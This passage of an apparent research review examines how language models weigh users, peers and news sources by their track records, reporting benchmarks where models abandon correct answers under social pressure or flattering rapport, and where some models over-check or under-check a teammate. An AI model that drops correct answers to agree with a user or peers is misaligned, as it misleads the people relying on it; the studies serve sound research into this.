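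The wording of the suggestion also mattered. Models generally switched more often when the user wrote "I believe" that the new option was correct, and more often still when the user said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. The experimenters describe this as the effect of the user's perceived expertise, but the expert is someone the user quotes. Citing an expert made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more often even when their answers had been consistent, while for GPT-5.4 it changed only how switching grew with uncertainty. A job title suggests a good record without giving one, so these results don't show how the models would respond to a user who had actually been right.

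### Judging a source and using the judgement

When a model is told how accurate a source is, it doesn't have to judge this itself. People rarely provide this information, so a model that reads a claim on a news site has to rely on what it knows about the site. It may misjudge the site's reliability, or judge it correctly but fail to act on that judgement.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that measures both failures. They asked 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a news outlet had given a certain figure. This figure was either the true value or a third, half, twice or three times that value. They used 132 real outlets with published reliability scores. When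 two outlets made the same claim, a model that considered reliability would usually move its answer further toward the claim from the more reliable outlet. The models did so 51% to 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. They responded slightly more to an outlet's popularity than to its reliability, and larger and newer models were no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

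In another condition, the models rated each outlet's reliability before reconsidering their answer. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they knew something about the outlets but misjudged many of them. The amount they changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.09 with the published scores and 0.46 with their own ratings. The correlation with their own ratings would have been much closer to 1 if they had applied those ratings consistently, and even 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings influenced them. Unexpected claims can lower a speaker's credibility, as in the experiment with the nurse, and a model that rated an outlet poorly because its figure looked wrong would also have changed its answer less for that reason.

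*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, found a similar gap between recognising a bad source and ignoring it. It told models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had no better source. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy information nearly every time. They did much better on a task where a dubious source competed with another, so they could evidently tell the two apart.

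To test both abilities, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told models that a source's past forecasts had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time, and that the source now put a coin's chance of heads at, for example, 75%. A model should discount the less accurate source from the start. If that source is right 55% of the time and otherwise uninformative, its forecast of 75% should raise an estimate from 50% to about 64%, rather than 75%. The model should also abandon the less accurate source's forecast sooner when new tosses contradict it.

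Of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less reliable source's figure at first and gave it up more readily after new evidence. Its estimates first moved 99% of the way to the figure from the source described as 95% reliable and 82% of the way to the figure from the 55% source, well above the 55% that the weaker source warranted. After sixteen new tosses, it kept 83% of the first figure's effect and 45% of the second's. Gemma-3-27B accepted both figures in full at first, and Llama-3.1-8B ignored reliability at both stages. Qwen3-8B accepted both figures at first but gave up the weaker source's more readily.

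### Why deference rises but does not reach zero

These results conflict less than they seem to. Models can often tell which of two sources is better, especially when a prompt states it or puts the sources side by side, and they follow the better one more. But they give every source too much weight to begin with, so a source that deserves none still gets some. The test of user against professor only requires models to rank the sources, and the frontier models did well on it. The test with a predictor that is never right measures the weight models start with, and the small models failed it badly. In the test with news outlets, reliability had almost no effect because the models had to judge it themselves, did so only moderately well, and then made limited use of their judgments.

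Training that rewards following hints could produce this pattern. Guo and colleagues taught a tiny model an artificial task with two sources of hints, one informative and one useless, then rewarded it equally for following either. Afterwards the model shifted substantially towards the useless source's hints but still followed the informative source more. This shows that such a reward is enough to create the pattern, but not that the language models acquired it this way.

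It is unclear how much of this applies to the strongest models. The models shown to defer to a source with 0% accuracy had two to three billion parameters, and the frontier models were not tested with a source below 20%. Claude Opus 5 resisted most claims regardless of who made them, so it may defer little to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's unsupported answer 78% of the time, which suggests that greater capability alone doesn't remove the problem.

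### Why a percentage may act differently from a history

A user's record normally builds up over a conversation rather than being stated as a percentage. Even a perfect reasoner would treat the two differently, because a percentage doesn't show how many cases it covers. On a question with four options, nine successes in ten justifies a multiplier of 15, while a long-run accuracy of 90% justifies 27. If a note says only that a source is right 90% of the time, the model has to guess which multiplier applies.

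Language models also respond to the form of evidence when its content is identical. Li and colleagues gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters either a list of 64 coin tosses or a sentence with the number of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and calculated how many of these the model treated as equal to the old evidence. The right answer is 64 in both cases. The list counted as 20 to 53 tosses and the sentence as 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts and added them up, and both forms then counted as 58 to 67 tosses.

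In the smaller models, the list and the sentence also affected different kinds of output. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the list of 64 had almost no effect on its answer, but a source's stated figure moved the answer nearly all the way to that figure. When the model continued the sequence instead, the list had a strong effect and the source's figure had almost none. If a user's successes work in the same way, a run of "you're right" could make a model more likely to say it again without changing its answer to a direct question about how reliable the user is. However, coin tosses are much simpler than a conversation, and the larger models' direct estimates did follow the list.

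Unlike a bare percentage, a history also shows what the speaker was right about, and it can include how they reached their judgments. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log of weekly river forecasts in which one villager was right 18 times out of 20 and another 10 times out of 20. On new forecasts, the models gave a claim 16 to 41 points more credence, on a scale of 100, when the better forecaster made it. Five of them also favored him on natural explanations of local events, such as a fever caused by goat pens (by 18 to 30 points), but hardly at all on explanations involving spirits (by 6 points at most). Llama-3.3-70B favored him on neither. When he said his forecasts came from a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models gave his record less weight on natural causes, although the log was the same.

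## What models do when earlier rounds show who was right

Most experiments that show a model a track record, instead of stating one, use other AI agents in place of the user. The agents answer several quiz questions in the model's context and then answer one more, often wrongly. The experiments measure whether the earlier rounds change the model's answer. None of them varies a user's record or measures how much checking the model does.

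### Six peers who are right until the last round

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, modelled their benchmark, BenchForm, on the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which one real participant answers after a group of actors. BenchForm has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. The model first answers each question alone. In the main tests that follow, six scripted peers all give the same answer before the model answers.

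The no-history baseline has a single round, in which the peers are wrong. In the Trust protocol, the peers are right for five rounds and then give a wrong answer to the target question. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were right, so it must judge those answers itself to learn that the peers have a good record.

The table shows how often each model got a question wrong after answering it correctly alone. The first two columns of figures are flip rates. The last column comes from the Doubt protocol, a reversed version of the test in which the peers are wrong in the early rounds and right in the final round.

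| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Wrong peers after five correct rounds | Correct peers after five wrong rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
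| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |

Five rounds in which the peers were right raised Llama3-70B's flip rate from 14.7% to 44.4% and GPT-4o's from 24.4% to 37.9%, but lowered Gemma2-27B's from 39.7% to 28.4%. The four models that flipped most often without a history flipped less with one. The other five flipped more, though Qwen2-72B hardly changed. A good record can raise the flip rate more in a model that usually keeps its own answer than in one that already follows almost anything six peers say. The rate may fall in the second kind of model because a long history draws its attention away from the last round.

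Some of the extra flips may have been reasonable. Suppose a question has four options and the six peers count as one source, since they always agree. Their endorsement should multiply an option's odds by 3 with no history and by 18 after they have been right in all five earlier rounds. A model that gave its own answer 90% and the peers' answer 3% should keep its own in both cases. If it gave them 70% and 10%, it should keep its own answer with no history and switch after the five correct rounds. A good record should make a model abandon some correct answers, mainly those it was unsure of. Weng and colleagues did not measure how sure the models were, so we can't tell from their results how much of Llama3-70B's 30-point rise was excessive.

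The length of the record is more informative. With one earlier round instead of five, Llama3-70B's flip rate was 33.9%, so about two thirds of the rise came with the first round. By the same arithmetic, one success should double the multiplier, from 3 to 6, and the next four should triple it, from 6 to 18, so the later rounds should have mattered at least as much as the first. Perhaps any earlier round made Llama3-70B more likely to give way, whatever that round showed about the peers.

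### The missing neutral history

BenchForm cannot rule this out, because the Trust protocol adds two things to the baseline at once, five rounds of text and peers who are right in those rounds. A neutral history would keep the five rounds, but the peers would be right only about as often as a stranger would be. The difference in results between that condition and the Trust protocol would be the effect of the record.

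The Doubt protocol is no substitute, because it changes the peers' last answer along with their record. Its results are also hard to explain as distrust. Llama3-70B abandoned 69.9% of the answers it had got right alone, even though all six peers were now giving those same answers. After five failures out of five, a source's expected accuracy is 1/7, and its endorsement should halve an option's odds. A model 90% sure of an answer should drop to about 82% and keep it. Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to doubt peers more readily than to trust them. Five rounds of wrong answers may instead lead a model to produce another wrong answer. In one case they describe, Llama3-70B reasoned to the correct answer and then chose a wrong one.

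Another experiment makes it less likely that Llama3-70B was tracking who had been right. Weng and colleagues split the group by switching some peers from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in every round. In the Doubt version with an even split, three peers had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right, and the other three had been right and were now wrong. A model that followed the peers with the good record would have made many mistakes. Llama3-70B lost only 32.6% of its correct answers, less than half the share it lost when all six peers had been wrong and were now right.

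The most useful missing condition would have peers who are wrong in the early rounds and again in the last. If Llama3-70B's flip rate in that condition were also about 44%, the peers' earlier accuracy would have had no effect on it. If the rate were close to 15%, their accuracy would explain most of the rise.

Asking models to explain their answers would not reliably show whether other agents had influenced them. Weng and colleagues had two models explain 514 answers that differed in correctness from those the models had given alone. Llama3-70B acknowledged the other agents' influence in 160 of its 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of its 260.

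### Peers who used to agree with the model

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) held the length of the history constant. Its benchmark, KAIROS, gives the model four earlier rounds of a quiz, including its own answers and those of three to six peers. Song and colleagues varied how often the peers gave the same answer as the model, which they call the trust level. At 0 the peers disagreed with the model in all four rounds, and at 100 they agreed in all four.

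This record shows how often the peers agreed with the model, not necessarily how often they were right. Qwen2.5-14B answered about 64% of the test questions correctly on its own. If the earlier questions were about as hard, peers who always agreed with it were also right about 64% of the time. The 2026 version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, replaces "trust" with "rapport", which better describes what the experiment varies.

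The peers' answers to the new question depend on how the model answered it alone. If the model was right, the peers can repeat its answer, give the wrong option it considered most likely, or give the one it considered least likely. If the model was wrong, they can repeat its mistake or give the correct answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's results at the two ends of the scale.

| What the peers say | What the figures count | Trust level 0 | Trust level 100 |
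|---|---|---|---|
| The most plausible wrong option | Correct answers kept | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| The least plausible wrong option | Correct answers kept | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| The model's own correct answer | Correct answers kept | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| The correct answer, after a mistake | Mistakes corrected | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| The model's own mistake | Mistakes corrected | 9.2% | 2.9% |

When the peers had always agreed with it before, Qwen2.5-14B gave up many more of its correct answers but accepted only slightly more corrections. Its flip rate against an implausible wrong option rose from 26.4% to 48.8%, while the share of mistakes it corrected with the peers' help rose by 5.4 points. The model also stopped taking into account how believable the peers' answer was. If it had been weighing that answer against its own knowledge, it would have found an implausible option easier to reject than a plausible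 one. It did at trust level 0, but no longer did at 100.

Song and colleagues estimated the model's confidence from how much its answers varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. The history changed which answer the model chose, but its estimated confidence stayed about the same at every trust level.

KAIROS also doesn't compare any trust level with having no history. Peers at trust level 0 had disagreed with the model four times in a row, which could make it less likely to follow them. The 13.5-point and 22.4-point drops therefore combine the effects of past agreement and past disagreement. Song and colleagues report that resistance to opposing peers fell as trust rose and was lowest at 100, but a new user has no record of agreeing or disagreeing with the model.

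A user has the same kind of record if an assistant has kept agreeing with her without checking. That record should carry no weight when she and the model disagree, yet in KAIROS, peers with such a record made Qwen2.5-14B give way when they disagreed with it. It is unclear how far this extends to stronger models. In the 2025 version, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost a larger share of their accuracy among peers than models with 3 billion did, but *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* concludes that larger models are more resilient to social influence.

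### When the new answers outweigh the history

The history made much less difference in a test by Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They used one peer who was right in all five earlier rounds and the current one, and another who was wrong every time. They trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on cases like this by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and coding questions. Always copying the peer with the good record would have earned a perfect score. After training, the models scored between 43% and 87%, so they had not learned to copy that peer consistently.

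Zhou and colleagues then ran a Flip test, which swapped the two peers' roles in the last round so that the reliable one was wrong and the unreliable one was right. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly, but accuracy changed by between −10.8 and +8.2 points. When the peers showed their reasoning as well as their answers, it never fell by more than 5.4 points. In the All-Wrong test, both peers gave wrong answers in the last round, and accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points. Qwen solved only 5.4% of the mathematics questions after seeing two wrong answers without reasoning, while a version trained without peers solved 64.9%.

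Both results make sense if the models mostly chose between the peers' two answers. They could often tell which was better, whoever gave it, but seldom came up with a third. Training encouraged this, because one of the two answers was always right. However, the test sets were small. The mathematics scores are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests there were 37 questions, so the 10.8-point drop amounts to four questions.

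The Flip test also differed from BenchForm's Trust protocol in that one peer still gave the correct answer, which a model could recognise on its merits. When all six peers in BenchForm named the same wrong option, the model had to defend its own answer without support. The designer's message about lunches is closer to the BenchForm case, because no other speaker mentions the 50% limit and the assistant has to remember it or look it up.

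Larger models are good at identifying a reliable peer when asked. In a harder version with four peers, only one of them reliable, Zhou and colleagues gave the models only the history and asked who was the most trustworthy. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the right peer between 85% and 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. To help the models use the record, Zhou and colleagues then had each one answer a new question with its own summary of the peers' reliability in place of the history.

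With these summaries, the Flip test had a large effect on some models. When the reliable peer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. It had scored 85.6% without peers, so it gave up many answers it could have worked out alone. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, but GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini checked the trusted peer's answer against its own reasoning more effectively.

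The Flip test was not run on these larger models with the original history in place of a summary. Writing "this peer is the most reliable" may therefore have created much of the reliance, because it turned a record of past answers into an explicit statement about the peer. Something similar could happen when a summary replaces the early turns of a long chat.

### From river levels to village fevers

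In the quizzes, the peers build their record on questions much like the one they later get wrong. The designer builds hers on spreadsheet entries and then makes a claim about tax law. Guan's third study, in which two villagers forecast river levels, tests how far a record carries over to another subject. The models could also see in its log what the river did each week, so they could count each villager's correct forecasts without having to judge for themselves which were right. When asked whom they would consult, all six models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time.

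On new river forecasts, the models responded roughly in proportion to the record. A villager who was right 18 times out of 20 has an expected accuracy of 86%, and one who was right ten times out of 20 has an expected accuracy of 50%. A model that thought a forecast equally likely to be true or false should therefore find it 36 points more likely on the better villager's word than on the other's. Guan measured gaps of 16 to 41 points. Most were fairly close to 36, and where the models missed by the most, they gave the record too little weight.

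The gap should shrink when the villagers explain why the summer fever comes or why the tower bell cracked. If a model assigned equal probability to forecasting skill carrying over fully and not at all, the gap would be 18 points, again starting from even odds. The five models that applied the forecasting record to natural explanations all had gaps at least that large. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster about as much extra credence on these explanations as on the river, with no visible adjustment for the change of subject. Llama-3.3-70B, the exception, did not apply the record even to other claims about the same river, such as one about how deep the ford used to be before there was a bridge.

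The models relied less on the better forecaster's record when they already knew about the subject. Guan had the villagers endorse scientific statements about the real world, most of them well established, such as that the moon causes tides. The models already rated these between 77 and 89 out of 100 on average, and the better forecaster's endorsement changed the ratings by at most 11 points. But when he endorsed six religious claims, such as that God answers prayer, DeepSeek-V3 rated them 31.5 points higher than when the other villager did, even though skill at predicting a river is poor evidence about prayer. Four of the other models gave these claims nearly the same ratings whichever man endorsed them, and GPT-5 rated them about 11 points higher when the better forecaster did.

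The record might have had little effect on claims about village spirits because the models gave those claims almost no credence to begin with, and multiplying a number near zero changes it very little. To test this, Guan told the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting credence to between 26 and 63 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster 25 to 27 extra points on natural causes and only 5 to 9 on spiritual ones. DeepSeek-V3 kept a smaller gap in the same direction. The difference disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, so low starting credence probably explains that model's earlier result.

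The extra points Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the forecaster also depended on how he said he made his predictions. In the village with spirits, the model gave him 3 extra points on spiritual explanations when he said he read a measuring post, and 14 when he said a river spirit informed him. This is the right kind of adjustment, because successes he credited to a spirit would be some evidence that he had access to the spirits.

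Guan never specifies what really caused the village events, so these results show how far the models applied a record to new claims, not how many mistakes this led them to make. An assistant that knows the 50% limit well might give the designer's record little weight when judging her rule, as the models did when a claim challenged established science. If it only vaguely remembers the limit, her rule is more like an explanation of the summer fever, and the assistant could give her three good catches in a spreadsheet much more weight than it should.

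### Six peers and one user

Six peers who agree can be much stronger evidence than one user. If they were independent strangers answering a question with four options, each would multiply the odds by 3. Together they would multiply the odds by 729, enough to raise a claim's probability from 1% to 88% before anyone had a record. If they copied one another, the combined multiplier would still be 3. The peers in BenchForm always agree, and the model cannot tell why, so some of its flips may be a sensible response to apparent consensus. A single user starts with a multiplier of 3 at most, which leaves more room for her record to make a difference.

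Unanimity also affects models in ways that have little to do with evidence. One dissenting peer sharply reduced Llama3-70B's conformity, as it often does in people, but raised Qwen2-72B's flip rate in the Trust protocol from about 30% to 39.9%. Because the direction of the effect varies between models, nobody can estimate a single user's influence by scaling down the influence of six peers.

The user also builds a record differently from the peers in these quizzes, who answer before the model does and never comment on its work. In KAIROS, peers earn their trust level by agreeing with the model, whereas the designer earned trust by correcting the assistant. Her claim about lunches is also an instruction.

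## Whether models spend less effort on checking

An assistant that deletes the designer's 50% may have misread the IRS guide or never opened it. A quiz that records only answers counts both as the same mistake. The password game in Chen can be used to distinguish such cases because it records every check a model pays for, but the track record in that game belongs to an AI teammate, not a user.

### A game in which every check costs a coin

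Chen calls the players A, B, C and D. The model under test plays A, B and C, and D is the scripted teammate. Each player starts a game with four coins and the solution to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it can see which players have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, a player has three options:

- It can pass.
- It can pay a coin to see another player's puzzle and solve it. If it gets the same answer, its name joins the endorsements. If it gets a different one, a rival answer appears beside the original.
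- It can offer a password made up of endorsed answers.

A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the player who offered it. If nobody offers a password, a random player dies. Players who escape score the coins they have left, and the dead score zero.

D always holds the fourth puzzle, so checking that puzzle means checking D. In the main condition, D is right in every game. Chen counts only the no-history baseline games in which D was also right, so the two conditions differ only in what the players remember. The table shows the total number of checks A, B and C bought per game. In the last column, D was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten.

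| Model | No history | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models checked 58% to 85% less than without a history. Each figure in the middle column comes from only five runs, but these drops are too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini made fewer checks, but Chen is inconsistent about whether the drop is statistically significant.

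Most of the checks that disappeared were on A, B and C. Without a history, about 24% of Opus's checks and 7% of GPT-5.1's went to D's puzzle. Multiplying such shares by the totals suggests that checks on D account for roughly 30% of Opus's drop and 6% of GPT-5.1's. A, B and C probably had good records too, because the puzzles use only one- and two-digit numbers. One Opus player wrote that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in a single round. The record that reduced checking was therefore largely the whole team's. The players may also have learned to finish quickly, and a one-round game has no later rounds in which to check.

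The last column helps to separate these explanations, because the players remember earlier games in that condition too. After one early failure by D, GPT-5.1 bought nearly three times as many checks as it did when D's record was spotless, and Gemini 3.1 Pro bought more than four times as many, so D's record clearly mattered to both. Sonnet 4.6 bought the same number either way. Perhaps a single failure had little effect on Sonnet once D had been right several times, or perhaps its drop from 5.30 came mainly from learning how to play.

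### When checking less is correct

The scoring determines when a player should stop checking D. Suppose a player has all four coins, is sure of the other three answers, and is about to offer the password. If it doesn't check D's answer, it keeps all four coins with probability r, where r is D's accuracy, and otherwise dies, so it can expect 4r coins. If it spends a coin on a check, it escapes with three. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if r is below 75%.

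Under the uniform prior, D's expected accuracy is 75% after two correct games and 80% after three, so the player should stop checking after about two or three correct games. If D was wrong in the first game, it needs six correct games to pass 75%. A player that expects any AI teammate to manage two-digit arithmetic should stop checking sooner.

By this standard, much of the drop in checking shown in the table is correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the mistake by continuing to buy nearly six checks a game. Research on people makes the same distinction. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally require that someone monitors a machine less than they should and that failures follow, so checking a reliable partner less is not complacency in itself. The designer's lunch rule is still worth checking because opening the IRS guide takes very little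 effort compared with the consequences of a wrong tax return.

### After the teammate makes a mistake

Chen also had D fail twice, at different points in a run of eleven games. The table shows how the two Claude models responded, counting only the games where D was right.

| Games D got wrong | Opus 4.6: checks per game | Opus 4.6: share aimed at D | Sonnet 4.6: checks per game | Sonnet 4.6: share aimed at D |
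|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |

Both models checked more when D was right for three games and then failed twice than when D had never failed or when one or both failures came at the start. Even then, they bought only about half as many checks as they did without a history.

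The spacing of D's failures changed whom the models checked. When D failed twice in a row at the start, the models aimed more than half of their later checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, they bought almost the same number of checks but aimed far fewer at D. A player that simply counted failures should have suspected D at least as much in the second case, since one of D's failures was more recent. Chen suggests that the models compress their history into a story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" and two scattered ones don't.

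Models also differed in which players they checked after a single early failure. GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at D from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. The Claude models kept that share at about a quarter and rechecked the whole team, including players that had never made a mistake.

The extra checking decreased as D continued to be right, but within eleven games most models did not return to the level of checking they gave a D that had never failed. Some models checked D less if it had built a good record before failing than if it had failed at the start, while others checked it more. In the last three games, Opus directed 39% of its checks at D if D had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55% if D had failed in games 1 and 2. The pattern was reversed for GPT-5.1 (92% after the later failures and 82% after the early ones) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43% and 21%).

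Game 4 in the bottom row is the closest match to the designer's message about lunches, because D has been right three times and is now wrong. The counts leave that game out, so they don't show how many players checked before relying on D, but the scores include it. Opus and Sonnet earned 2.47 and 2.40 coins per player per game when D failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 2.68 and 2.71 when it failed in games 1 and 2. They may have lost those coins by relying on D just as it began to fail. However, each condition had only ten runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better with the later failures (2.57 against 1.92), perhaps because early failures made it check more for the rest of the run.

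### The cost of checking everything

Gemini 2.5 Flash never learned to rely on its teammates, and it had the lowest score in all six conditions. When D was always right, Flash earned 0.86 coins per player per game, while GPT-5.1 earned 3.80 out of a possible 4. In the conditions where D sometimes failed, 44% of Flash's players survived a game, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Rounds in which nobody offered a password accounted for 99% of Flash's deaths.

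The checking did prevent wrong passwords. Chen's figures imply that a wrong password killed a Flash player less than 1% of the time and a GPT-5.1 player about 5% of the time. But delay killed far more Flash players than checking saved. Chen designed the game to punish delay, whereas an assistant can spend another minute on a tax question without that kind of harm.

The scenarios in Chu and Huang show more exactly when caution is excessive. In one, a partner does a small job of type X, then a job of an unrelated type Y, then a large job of type X. For each job, the model can rely on the partner or buy a backup that guarantees the result.

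1. The partner starts with a 70% chance of being good at X, and a success on the first job raises this to 87.5%.
2. A software change then makes that result less informative, which lowers the figure to 72.5%. The partner's chance of succeeding at the last job is 73.5%.
3. A failure on that job would cost 12, so relying on the partner has an expected cost of 3.18. The backup costs 3.50, so the model should rely on the partner.
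4. If the partner had failed the first job, relying on it would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the model should buy the backup.

The result of the Y job changes none of this.

Chu and Huang gave the 324 scenarios to seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of them, so a strong model can solve nearly all of the problems. The other six models made many more mistakes, some of them about checking. In 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was the best choice in 42 of these, and skipping the test was best in the other 32.

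| Model | Unnecessary tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

The models paid for unnecessary tests more often than they skipped useful ones. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would not have reduced later costs at all. Haiku often made both kinds of mistake, so a single scale from trusting to suspicious can't describe its behaviour.

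The models made these choices before their partners had done anything, so the table shows how much the models check before there is a record. Sonnet 5 starts out checking too much, so its decisions could improve if a good record made it check somewhat less.

For another part of the benchmark, Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the partner had done or in the rules behind it, and asked for one decision after each history. Sonnet 5 changed its choice in every pair that called for a change and in no others, but it made the best choice after both histories in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the cheapest contract was best if the partner had just passed a quality check, and a more expensive performance contract was best if it had failed. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the performance contract after the pass and an even stronger guarantee after the failure. Both models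 adjusted to the record in the right direction but bought too much protection in both cases.

To test whether these mistakes came from misjudging the partner's reliability, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, updated after each result. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its decisions but got three wrong that had been right. Haiku corrected six and got five newly wrong. Qwen's flawless scenarios rose from 12 to 20, but much of that gain came from giving fewer unreadable answers. Sol's fell from 24 to 23. Evidently, knowing how reliable a partner is isn't enough for a model to decide correctly.

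Sonnet 5 also missed chances to learn about partners without a formal test. In one scenario, the model can reserve the routes of two advisers at an immediate expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Relying on one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over all three stages from 9.28 to 8.68. In all seven scenarios of this kind, Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower immediate cost. When Chu and Huang offered it a paid audit in seven matching scenarios, it correctly bought the audit every time. Counting formal checks would make the same model look diligent in the audit scenarios and careless in the others.

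### Skipping checks that rarely find an error

Some engineers now reduce checking on purpose. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often recheck steps they have already completed. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 85% to 95% of these rechecks on mathematics problems only confirmed the model's earlier result. They built a system that uses the results of past rechecks to decide which new ones to allow.

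1. They collected about 10,000 earlier rechecks and had GPT-5 label each one according to whether it had found an error.
2. When the model starts a new recheck, a small classifier detects it, and a search retrieves the 30 most similar cases from the collection.
3. If more than 80% of those cases found no error, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning, telling it that the result needs no further checking. Otherwise the recheck goes ahead.

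This shortened the reasoning of three models by 8% to 9% on average, while their average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 percentage points. Blocking every recheck shortened it by 11% to 13% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, the extra 3% reduction in length lowered accuracy by nearly two points. Most of the benefit of rechecking came from the few rechecks that the record marked as worthwhile.

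This record covers the model's own work, not a user's claims, but it avoids two weaknesses that a user's record can have. It consists of checks that actually took place, and it is specific, because the system compares each step with similar earlier ones, such as derivatives of the same form. A system that treated the lunch rule this way would search for the designer's earlier claims about tax law and find none.

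### Complacency in people

People check reliable machines less too, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that they miss failures as a result. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant, at a high or a low level, for some people and alternated every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well and the difference between the groups disappeared, so competing demands on attention seem to be part of the cause.

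In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels and flow readings, and the computer logged every click. Half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start, and half didn't. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave a wrong diagnosis.

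Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen its early mistake looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't seen it. The difference in final diagnoses was larger. Of all 88 students, 2 of the 44 who had seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. Whether the aid had been right 5 times or 20 times before that diagnosis made no significant difference.

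The students cut back on checking far less than most of Chen's models did. They had reasons to keep checking, since they could get a reading with one click and the experimenters had warned them to verify every diagnosis. Chen's players paid a quarter of their coins for one check. In both experiments, though, an early failure had a lasting effect. The students' stated trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and their checking stayed high throughout. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome it.

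### Checks that don't prevent the mistake

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong. When Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Someone who saw only a log of their clicks would have thought they had checked the diagnosis properly.

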